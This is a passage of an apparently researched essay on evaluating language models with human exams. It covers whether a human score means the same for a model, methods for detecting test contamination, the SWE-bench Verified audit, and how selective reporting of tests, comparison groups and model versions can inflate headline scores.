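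All of this evidence is about people. A developer can train a model heavily on one kind of problem and barely touch another, so these correlations don't tell us which abilities go together in a model (whether models have a general factor of their own is a separate question). In Li and colleagues' results, Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, answered 71% of the medical licensing questions correctly but only 23% of the mathematics questions from the SAT, about the score expected from guessing among four options. It's hard to imagine a medical student with those marks. Leaked questions may account for some of the 71%, and stronger models score more evenly across subjects. GPT-5 scored between 92% and 98% on all four of the question sets that Li and colleagues used.

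### What is hard for people and what is hard for models

Li and colleagues also tested whether the difficulty of a question carries over from people to models. They recorded which questions each of 21 language models got right, then fitted the formula above, with *a* fixed at 1, to estimate each question's difficulty for models. They compared these difficulties with those for people. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups rank the questions in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated.

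| Questions | Correlation between model and human difficulty | Share of the hardest third for people that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing (667) | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading (793) | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing (1,338) | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics (1,385) | 0.39 | 32.2% |

Examiners include hard questions that only the best candidates should get right. On the licensing exam, at least 19 of the 21 models solved most of those questions, including models that nobody would trust to treat patients. Such questions therefore can't distinguish a model with a deep grasp of medicine from one with a shallow one.

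The correlation of 0.13 is less dramatic than it looks, though, because over 90% of the models solved about three quarters of the licensing questions, which leaves little difference in difficulty to rank. The models also rarely failed questions that people find easy. Of the third that were easiest for people, at most 1.3% were questions that most models got wrong.

Säuberli and colleagues found similar results without the strongest models. They gave 18 open models 549 questions from American school tests in reading, history and economics, along with 504 Cambridge reading questions, and recorded how much probability each model put on the right answer. The models agreed best with people on the easier Cambridge texts, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.56. On some history questions for fourth-graders the correlation was negative, so the models tended to put more probability on the right answer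 when more children got the question wrong.

A human difficulty scale may still suit language models on a particular exam. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) reports correlations above 0.8 between question parameters estimated from GPT-3.5's answers and those estimated from people's answers on a college algebra test. But *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) finds in a review of earlier work that the agreement varies widely between subjects and tests, so researchers have to check whether the scale fits each exam.

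### Does the same score mean the same thing?

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models, whenever they took a test from one group of people to another. They ask for measurement invariance, which William Meredith defined in 1993 as follows:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is a candidate's answer, ξ (xi) is the trait that the test should measure, g is the candidate's group, and F is the probability distribution of the answers. The equation requires that once we know a candidate's ability, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answer. A mathematics question in dense prose violates this requirement if native speakers do better on it than equally good mathematicians who are still learning the language. A gap in total scores isn't in itself a violation, because one group may know less. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for exam designers, warns that comparing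 totals alone can mislead for this reason. Researchers therefore compare candidates of equal ability, one question at a time, and call any remaining difference "differential item functioning".

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues made this comparison in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken and the 40 quantitative questions of a university entrance exam that over 4,800 people had taken. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times. In chemistry, the students averaged about 71% and the chatbots about 76%, but the two groups did well on different questions.

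| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |

One of the two statistical methods flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance questions after matching examinees by their scores on the remaining questions. Those counts need some caution because twenty runs of one chatbot resemble each other far more than twenty students do. The chatbots also received each exam as a single PDF with figures and formulas, so some of their errors may come from misreading the page rather than from chemistry. Even so, a teacher who saw only the 76% would make bad guesses about what the chatbots could do.

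Invariance can also fail among models when only the language of the test changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how difficult the same questions are for models in English and in other languages. On a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of the questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, the average was 32%. Across both sets, the average shift in difficulty changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points.

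Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality questionnaire in which people rate how far they agree that they are "inventive" and find clever ways to do things. The answer should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the correlation between the answer and the trait was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 0.60² = 36% of the variation in answers. When they gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the correlation was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6%. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises other work in which three models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites.

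Sühr and colleagues conclude from results like these that reading a model's score as a human trait mistakes what kind of thing the score measures. They compare it to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which has no pulse even if the monitor displays a number. The questions may work differently for a model, and the model may not have the trait in the form that psychologists found in people. They also complain that researchers often run tests that the theory could hardly fail. For example, average human personality scores lie near the middle of the scale, but a program that always picks the same answer also scores near the middle, because some statements are worded in reverse.

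The argument is convincing for personality but only partly so for exams. A model's personality score is meaningless if it agrees with everything, but a model that answers a chemistry question correctly has still answered it, whatever we think of its traits. Sühr and colleagues do undermine the inference that a model that gets such questions right has the ability that those answers show in a student.

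### What exams don't ask

Exam designers drop questions that don't separate candidates, so an exam contains almost nothing that every candidate can do. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, based much of his case on this fact in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD written when GPT-3 was OpenAI's newest language model. He thought a program of that period might correctly answer a New York school exam question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, yet fail to answer "Is it possible to fold a watermelon?" No school exam includes the watermelon question, because every pupil would get it right.

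Davis makes the same point about admitting ignorance. Exams don't reward "I don't know", and at most they remove the advantage of guessing at random, but in a hospital or a law office it is very important to know when to stop and check. He adds that small changes in a question's format, which a person would hardly notice, can cause a program to fail, and that programs sometimes make errors no person would make. A short exam will probably miss these errors if they are rare. An error that occurs once in 1,000 answers has about an 82% chance of not appearing in a 200-question exam, but a service that gives a million answers a day would make it about 1,000 times daily.

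Much of Davis's evidence is out of date. He cited GPT-3's nonsense about stirring lemonade with a cigarette and doubted that text alone could teach a program enough about the world, but current models are far better at such things. His argument about exams doesn't depend on those examples, though, and odd failures lasted well beyond GPT-3. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) mentions AI that can solve a complex differential equation and also answer that 2.11 is greater than 2.9.

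There is also some evidence about whether models can tell which questions they get wrong. Li and colleagues had models rate how hard each question was and checked whether they gave higher ratings to the questions they had answered wrongly. When one wrongly answered question and one correctly answered question were picked at random, the wrongly answered one had the higher rating 56% of the time on average, and 67% of the time for GPT-5. Chance would give 50%. But the models were asked to judge difficulty for students, with the correct answer in view, and a model could do that badly and still know when it was unsure of its own answer. Li and colleagues' term for the result, "metacognitive blindness", is therefore too strong.

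### The case for taking exam scores seriously

Defenders of exams can drop the claim about traits and say only that a model that answers 95% of licensing questions can answer licensing questions, which many people would pay for. Sühr and colleagues don't dispute this, and Davis thinks the most reliable tests measure how well a system does a well-defined task in a particular workplace. But this narrower claim doesn't support the inference that an AGI announcement needs, because hardly anyone's job consists of answering multiple-choice questions.

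A more ambitious answer is to use a better exam. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (2024) compares models with people on an eighth-grade mathematics test that had been through full psychometric checks in 56 populations, and claims to be the first valid such comparison. Such a test is better than a home-made quiz, but showing that the questions work the same way in 56 groups of people doesn't show that they work that way for a model.

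High scores on many different exams are harder to dismiss than a high score on one. A calculator can pass a test of sums, but GPT-5 did well on medicine, reading, writing and mathematics. Suppose a narrow system has a 30% chance of passing any given exam through some trick that suits that exam, while a broadly able system has a 90% chance. One pass then triples the odds that a system is broadly able rather than narrow. Ten passes multiply those odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, if every exam needs a different trick, but only by three if one trick works on all ten.

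Exams in law, biology and history cover different subjects, and passing them all is good evidence of wide knowledge and of some skill in using it. But the exams are also alike in important ways, since they mostly consist of short questions with all the necessary information on the page and an answer the examiners already know. Averaging scores across many subjects doesn't remove this similarity, and it brings back the problem of how to weight them. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average counts law almost six times as much, although nobody chose that ratio on the grounds that law is a better sign of general intelligence.

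### When the patient has to ask the question

A large medical trial shows how much can depend on someone else having written the question. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 people in Great Britain, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, and gave them everyday medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had written. In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out, and in another, a new mother is constantly out of breath. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as see a GP or go to an emergency department.

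The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+), while the control group could use any source, such as a search engine or their own judgement. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that people with a model made no better decisions than the control group, although the models did well on standard tests of medical knowledge.

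The researchers found several reasons. Participants often didn't know which details the model needed. The models gave very different answers to slightly different wordings of a question, and they mixed good advice with bad, so users couldn't tell which was which. When the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, they saw people giving incomplete or wrong information and models sometimes giving misleading replies (Nature Asia, 2026). Tests in which a program played the patient had not predicted these problems.

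A doctor's work includes getting the relevant facts out of a patient who doesn't know what is relevant. A written exam doesn't test this, because the examiner has already put the age, the symptoms and the test results into the question. Blaming the users for the failures is therefore a fair defence of the models' medical knowledge, but not of their ability to do this part of a doctor's work.

The trial's main comparison found that the models didn't help, but it didn't find that they did harm, so the university's announcement went beyond that result when it spoke of danger. The participants were also acting out scenarios, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

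All three models in the trial date from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking follow-up questions and giving consistent advice, but exam scores can't show whether they are. On Li and colleagues' 667 licensing questions, GPT-4o, one of the models in the trial, got 95.2% right and GPT-5 got 94.6%, a difference of about four questions. These scores don't show whether GPT-5 is more useful to patients than GPT-4o. To find out, researchers would have to run the trial again with newer models.

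### What human exams are still good for

We can learn more from a model failing an exam than from it passing. A company may claim that its model matches qualified accountants at all their desk work. If the model then fails the accountants' written exam, and the harness didn't cause the failure, that is strong evidence against the claim, because the exam tests some of what accountants have shown they can do.

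Exams can also rank models, at least until the top scores bunch together. Sühr and colleagues cite work in which researchers rebuilt well-known image recognition test sets from scratch. The models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues add that such rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, so they don't support a comparison between a model and a person.

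Davis's advice is still useful to anyone writing a new exam for AI. He recommends including problems that look too easy to ask, putting them in several forms, drawing them from several sources, and adding some that require two skills at once. He also recommends reporting a system's strengths and weaknesses instead of a single mark out of 100.

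## Checking whether the test was in the training data

Even a well-designed exam is weak evidence of a model's ability if the model has already seen the questions. Contamination, which can be accidental, is the presence of test questions or answers, or close copies of them, in the model's training data or in material it can look up during the test.

### How test questions reach a model

A test gets into the training data most simply when a program that gathers web pages downloads an exact copy of the benchmark's published file of questions and answers.

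Paraphrases and translations can give away as much as exact copies. If someone describes an exam question from memory on a forum and someone else answers it, the training text will contain the substance of the question but few of its exact words. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) raises the possibility that candidates and other doctors discussed questions from Poland's specialist medical exams online before the official papers came out.

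Developers can also train a model on questions that resemble the test. For a school mathematics benchmark, they might commission thousands of problems in the same style. They might also train several versions of the model and release whichever scores best. Neither method puts test questions in the training data, but both raise the score by more than they raise the model's general skill at mathematics. A teacher who drills pupils on past papers does something similar, and few people would call that cheating, but it makes the score a worse guide to anything outside the test.

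A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test, even if its training text contained none of them.

### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to search the training text for stretches of each test question, but outsiders rarely have that text. The search works well for exact copies, but a search for, say, 50 identical characters in a row will miss translations and most paraphrases. It will also flag some questions that never leaked. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading benchmark whose passages come from Wikipedia. Training on Wikipedia exposes a model to the passages but not necessarily to the questions about them.

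Developers can then drop the flagged questions and recompute the score. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 300 leaked. A model gets 95% of the leaked questions right and 70% of the clean ones, so its reported score is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 77.5%. If the search finds all 300 leaked questions, the corrected score is 70%. The last row of the table shows the result if it finds only 200.

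| Questions | Number | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 775 | 77.5% |
| Leaked | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Clean | 700 | 490 | 70% |
| Left after the search removes 200 leaked questions | 800 | 585 | 73.1% |

The search missed 100 leaked questions, which keep the corrected score at 73.1%, so the correction removes only 4.4 of the 7.5 points of inflation. False alarms raise the corrected score further. If the search also flags 200 clean questions at random, leaked questions make up a larger share of the remaining 600, and the model gets 445 of those 600 right, or 74.2%.

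The correction can also make the score too low. Perhaps the leaked questions were easier than the rest, and the model would have got 80% of them right without having seen them. A fair score on all 1,000 questions would then be 73%, higher than the 70% from a perfect search.

For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI took exams from recent past papers and practice books, searched the training data for their questions, and reported GPT-4's scores with and without the flagged ones. On the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, the search flagged 39% of the questions. Removing them raised GPT-4's score from 161 to 167 on a scale from 120 to 180. The flagged questions were probably harder for GPT-4 than the others, in which case the comparison can't show how much it gained from having seen them.

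### Comparing older and newer questions

Outsiders can use dates instead. A model can't have trained on an exam that was published after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Poland's medical examiners published the papers in question on 3 April 2023. One version of GPT-4 had a cutoff of September 2021, so it couldn't have trained on them. A later version, which people would also call "GPT-4", had a cutoff of December 2023, so it might have.

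If a model does much worse on questions published after its training cutoff, contamination may have inflated its scores on the older ones. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) reports this comparison for a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. GPT-4 scored 0.338 out of 1 on the 2023 questions, which were too new to be in its training data, and 0.396 on the rest. Some of the older exams were easier, so contamination may explain little of the gap.

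A tester can separate the two explanations by giving both sets to a model whose training cutoff is earlier than both. If that model also scores six points lower on the newer set, the newer set is probably harder. The check also needs many questions. With 100 in each set and scores around 80%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 5.7 points, so even a ten-point gap could be chance. Testers also have to trust that the developer's stated cutoff covers every stage of training.

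There is some indirect evidence of this kind on newer models. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports how GPT-5 and three other models from 2025 did on Japan's national medical exams of 2019 and 2025. GPT-5 got 96.3% of the 793 questions right across the two exams, which limits how large the gap between them can be. If each year supplied about half the questions and GPT-5 made all its mistakes on the 2025 exam, it still got nearly 93% of that exam right. A leak of the 2019 exam therefore can't explain its high score, but this doesn't rule out a leak of the 2025 exam.

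### Testing the model's own probabilities

Oren and colleagues devised a test for people who can't see a model's training text but can find out what probability the model gives to any text they choose. Most benchmark files list their questions in an arbitrary order, so there is no reason for a model that has never seen the file to give that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A model that trained on the file tends to do so, because its training included predicting the second question after the first.

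In the basic version, the tester computes the probability of the whole list in its published order and then in, for example, 99 random orders. If the published order is more probable than all 99, the chance of that happening without contamination is 1 in 100. Stronger evidence would take a huge number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also cut the list into sections, shuffle the questions within each section, and check whether the published order is more probable than the average shuffle across the sections.

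They tried the method on a small model that they trained on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. The method detected all seven sets inserted at least ten times, but none of the three inserted once. In further trials, it began to detect sets at about four copies. The misses may not matter much, since earlier research that they cite found that a single copy barely affects a score.

Oren and colleagues ran the test on open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B with eight public benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) describes the same test on multilingual benchmarks, where it flagged four for possible contamination in seven-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral.

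A positive result is good evidence only if the published order is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues set aside 14 of the 57 parts of MMLU, the large academic benchmark, because they suspected the order of those parts wasn't. A negative result doesn't rule out much, because the test can't detect paraphrases, translations or training on similar questions. Nobody can run the test on a commercial model if the company provides only finished answers.

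### Writing a parallel test

Another approach is to write new questions that match the old ones and see whether scores fall. In 2024 the company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems from 2021. People wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models, and the 1,205 that passed the checks became a new set called GSM1k (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*).

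The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. When Zhang and colleagues showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two early models whose training data predated GSM8K also each scored about the same on both sets.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Most of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time lost little or nothing. Even the models that did worse could do some mathematics. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems.

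Exact copies of test questions in the training data don't fully explain the drops in scores. Models that gave the GSM8K questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave the questions a fairly low probability, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training on generated solutions passed on information about the test indirectly. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K questions, but their scores dropped very little.

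A parallel test can reveal inflated scores even when nobody knows what inflated them, which makes it more useful than a search for copies. But its questions have the same style as the old ones, so it will miss some of the benefit a model gets from heavy practice in that style. It is also less useful on a saturated benchmark, because a model that scores 97% on clean questions can gain at most three points from a leak.

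### Altering the questions

Changing existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, changing the names and numbers but keeping the solution steps the same. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, although GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

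Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant details to problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such questions lowered the accuracy of every model they tested, by over 65% for one small model. The researchers suggested that models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning.

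Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment on 20 of the original open models and found a much weaker result. When they treated the 50 versions of a problem as related rather than as independent questions, only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. When the researchers accounted for this, the effect disappeared in half of the remaining cases.

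The other 12 models may still have had some contamination, since 100 original problems are too few to reveal a small drop. Długosz and colleagues also didn't repeat the experiment with irrelevant details. But they showed that altering a question can accidentally change its difficulty, and that the original results were too weak to support a general claim that language models can't reason.

Medical questions raise the same problem. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took questions from MedQA, a public set of medical exam questions, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions in March and April 2025. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini's from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 81% to 43%.

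Bedi and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns. That is plausible, especially for Llama, but the altered questions may also be harder. To choose "none of the other answers", a candidate has to reject every other option, while the original only required recognising the right one. The researchers didn't test doctors on the two versions, so we don't know how far people's scores would fall. The two models built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least, but the experiment doesn't show how models released since would do.

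### Answers looked up during the test

All these checks concern what a model learned before the test. If the model can search the web during the test, testers also have to read the record of its searches. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for three kinds of leak in such records: web addresses that pointed to the benchmark, pages that contained the question or its source, and pages that contained both the question and its answer. They used pattern matching to find the addresses, text overlap to find the questions, and another language model to find the answers. When people checked the results on one benchmark, they found that the language model had caught 83% of the answer leaks.

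Most of the results are for Tongyi Deep Research, an open system that searches the web and writes up what it finds. It found the answers online to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. These figures don't measure how often a system needed the answers it found, since Tongyi's system got 89% of MedQA right with web search switched off.

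Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, based on 149 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic benchmark. This matches the gap between the system's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no sign of a leak (20.8%). But only three of the 149 questions had an answer leak, which can't have added more than two points. The rest of the gap may have arisen because the other 72 questions were easier, or by chance, since the standard error of a score on 77 questions is nearly five points. Web search raised the total score from 15.4% to 24.8%, so most of that gain seems to have come from something other than copied answers.

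### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of a programming benchmark shows how contamination and faulty marking can combine. SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real, public program and a description of a bug or missing feature in it. The model must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had experts check 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability.

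The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know why models still failed the rest. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

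In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

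The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems that were hard for o3, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Still, the 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full benchmark. If no model could fairly solve any of them, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, which is close to the best scores at the time.

A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a flawed test because it can reproduce the name the test expects. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and these account for 6.2 points on the benchmark. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the software version that introduced the option appeared in the model's written reasoning.

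To check more widely for contamination, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solutions and had it prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns to try to get them to reproduce those solutions. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three tested models reproduced original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions. Gemini reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification code.

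This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems. But OpenAI published examples instead of the share of problems each had memorised, and it had no clean version of the benchmark for comparison. The audit therefore doesn't show how many points contamination added to any model's score. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI had recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

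### How much of a score contamination explains

Contamination is common, but it rarely explains most of a strong model's score. The leading models of 2024 did about as well on GSM1k as on the public problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either the models' developers filtered the training text more carefully or the models were good enough to solve new problems anyway. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for only one of them.

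There is less direct evidence about current models. The 2026 repetition of GSM-Symbolic tested the same open models as the original, and the tests with altered medical questions date from early 2025. The SWE-bench audit examined newer models but didn't measure how much leakage inflated their scores. A score on a leaked test is therefore best treated as an upper estimate, not as zero.

### Keeping questions out of reach

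Benchmark authors can put their files behind a password and add a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that lets developers find the files and remove them from training data. Both measures are easy, but they depend on developers to filter carefully, and the string doesn't help if someone copies a question to another website without it.

A private test gives better protection, and ARC-AGI also has one. The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes and have to trust whoever runs the test. It also isn't perfectly private, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company's computers. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues held back some extra problems that no company had received. They also promised to publish all of GSM1k by June 2025 so that others could check their work.

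Dated questions let anyone compare a test's date with a model's training cutoff. But newer models may have been trained on those questions, so someone has to keep writing new ones and keep the difficulty constant. Templates can produce new versions of a question with little work, but they vary only a few features, and the GSM-Symbolic dispute shows that even changing the numbers can make a test harder.

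For models with web access, Wang and colleagues recommend testing in a closed environment that blocks pages with the answers, and keeping a full record of searches for others to inspect. Blocking the whole web would be simpler, but the test would no longer measure how well the system does research, which may be what the evaluators want to know.

The most thorough solution is to have experts write new tasks in private and have people grade the results. OpenAI did this for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, and calls the approach "resource-intensive". Even the simple school problems in GSM1k needed writers, independent solvers and a final quality review, and the researchers discarded over 40% of what the writers produced.

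## Checking how the tests, comparison groups and settings were chosen

Even if a model has never seen the questions on a test, its score can mislead. Before publishing a score, people choose the tests, the people to compare the model with, the version of the model and the settings. Any of these choices, even when made honestly, can raise the headline figure without making the system more capable.

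### Which tests

OpenAI published GPT-4's results on human exams in March 2023. The abstract of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* mentions only one exam, the bar exam that American lawyers must pass, and puts GPT-4 in about the top 10% of candidates. The full table has 34 results, and some are much worse.

| Exam | GPT-4's result | Percentile among people |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate admission test, verbal | 169 out of 170 | About 99th |
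| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 out of 400 | About 90th |
| Graduate admission test, writing | 4 out of 6 | About 54th |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 out of 5 | 43rd to 59th |
| AP English Literature | 2 out of 5 | 8th to 22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics competition) | 30 out of 150 | 6th to 12th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | Rating of 392 | Below 5th |

AP (Advanced Placement) exams cover university-level courses that American pupils take at school. Anyone could pick a few rows that make GPT-4 look like a brilliant student, or others that make it look like a failing one. Readers can see the spread because OpenAI published the bad results too. If a company ran 34 exams and published only the best ten results, each would be accurate, but together they would give a false picture, and outsiders might never find out.

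The exams OpenAI chose all suit a system that reads a page and writes an answer, so they aren't a random sample of everything people can do. For example, GPT-4 took only the theory sections of three sommelier exams, because it couldn't taste the wine.

Ease of marking also affects which benchmarks researchers build. Epoch AI, in *AI in math*, cites automatic checking of answers as one reason mathematics tests AI reasoning so clearly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% marked at least some answers by exact match with a key, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Many benchmarks can therefore share the same gaps.

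### Which people

The claim about the bar exam also depended on a comparison group that OpenAI didn't name. Its report gave no source for the 90th-percentile figure, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles for it. Eric Martínez, then a PhD candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that the figure roughly matched a chart for people who sat the Illinois bar exam in February. Most February candidates have failed the July exam, so they tend to score lower than candidates in general.

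Martínez then estimated GPT-4's percentile in other groups of candidates. He had an official average for first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half of the exam, and he used it for the essay half too because the examiners scale the two halves to match. For the whole exam, he estimated the spread of scores from New York's pass rate. He assumed throughout that scores follow a bell curve.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
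|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile on the whole exam among those who passed, but the 45th percentile in his results fits his other numbers better. Going by those numbers, about 30 in every 100 first-time candidates fail. If GPT-4 scored higher than 62 of the 100, it beat all 30 who failed and 32 of the 70 who passed, or about 46% of those who passed.

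The researchers who first calculated the percentile reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But his objection to using February candidates doesn't depend on the assumptions behind his exact figures. The essay marks are also uncertain, because the lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays did not report using an official marking scheme or being trained as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. Martínez calculates that if the essays deserved nine points less, they would fall below the 5th percentile of people who passed.

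None of this casts much doubt on the claim that GPT-4 passed, since it scored 28 points above the pass mark in most states that use the exam. A claim that it outperforms most lawyers requires a comparison with people who qualified, and GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle of that group. Even this percentile is hard to interpret, because candidates gain little by scoring far above the pass mark.

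### Which attempt

Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, each of which would get 80% of all possible questions of some type right. The developer tests each version on its own random set of 400 questions, so each score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top score will be about 83.1% through luck alone. If the developer publishes only that score, it will overstate the model's ability by about 3 points, even if nobody cheats. With two versions, the excess would be about 1.1 points, and with 27 it would be about 4.

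The excess is smaller if all the versions answer the same questions, because an easy set then helps them all equally. Versions also differ in ability, so picking the top scorer usually brings some real improvement. If true ability and luck each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points. The winner then scores about 4.4 points above the average version, but only half of that lead comes from ability. The developer can remove the half due to luck by testing the winner again on new questions and publishing the second score.

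This kind of selection caused a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a popular website that ranks language models. A visitor types in a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much as chess federations rate players. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many versions of their models in private and didn't have to publish all the scores. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google in early 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

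To see how much this could matter, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They also ran a simulation, but they report its results inconsistently. The gain is about 100 points for ten versions in a summary, but about 50 points for twenty in the main text.

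LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. By LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 versions raises the best score by around 11 points after 3,000 votes, and this gain disappears as new votes come in. LMArena also pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, that any developer could test privately if the site had capacity, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Both sides had something at stake, because several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own ranking.

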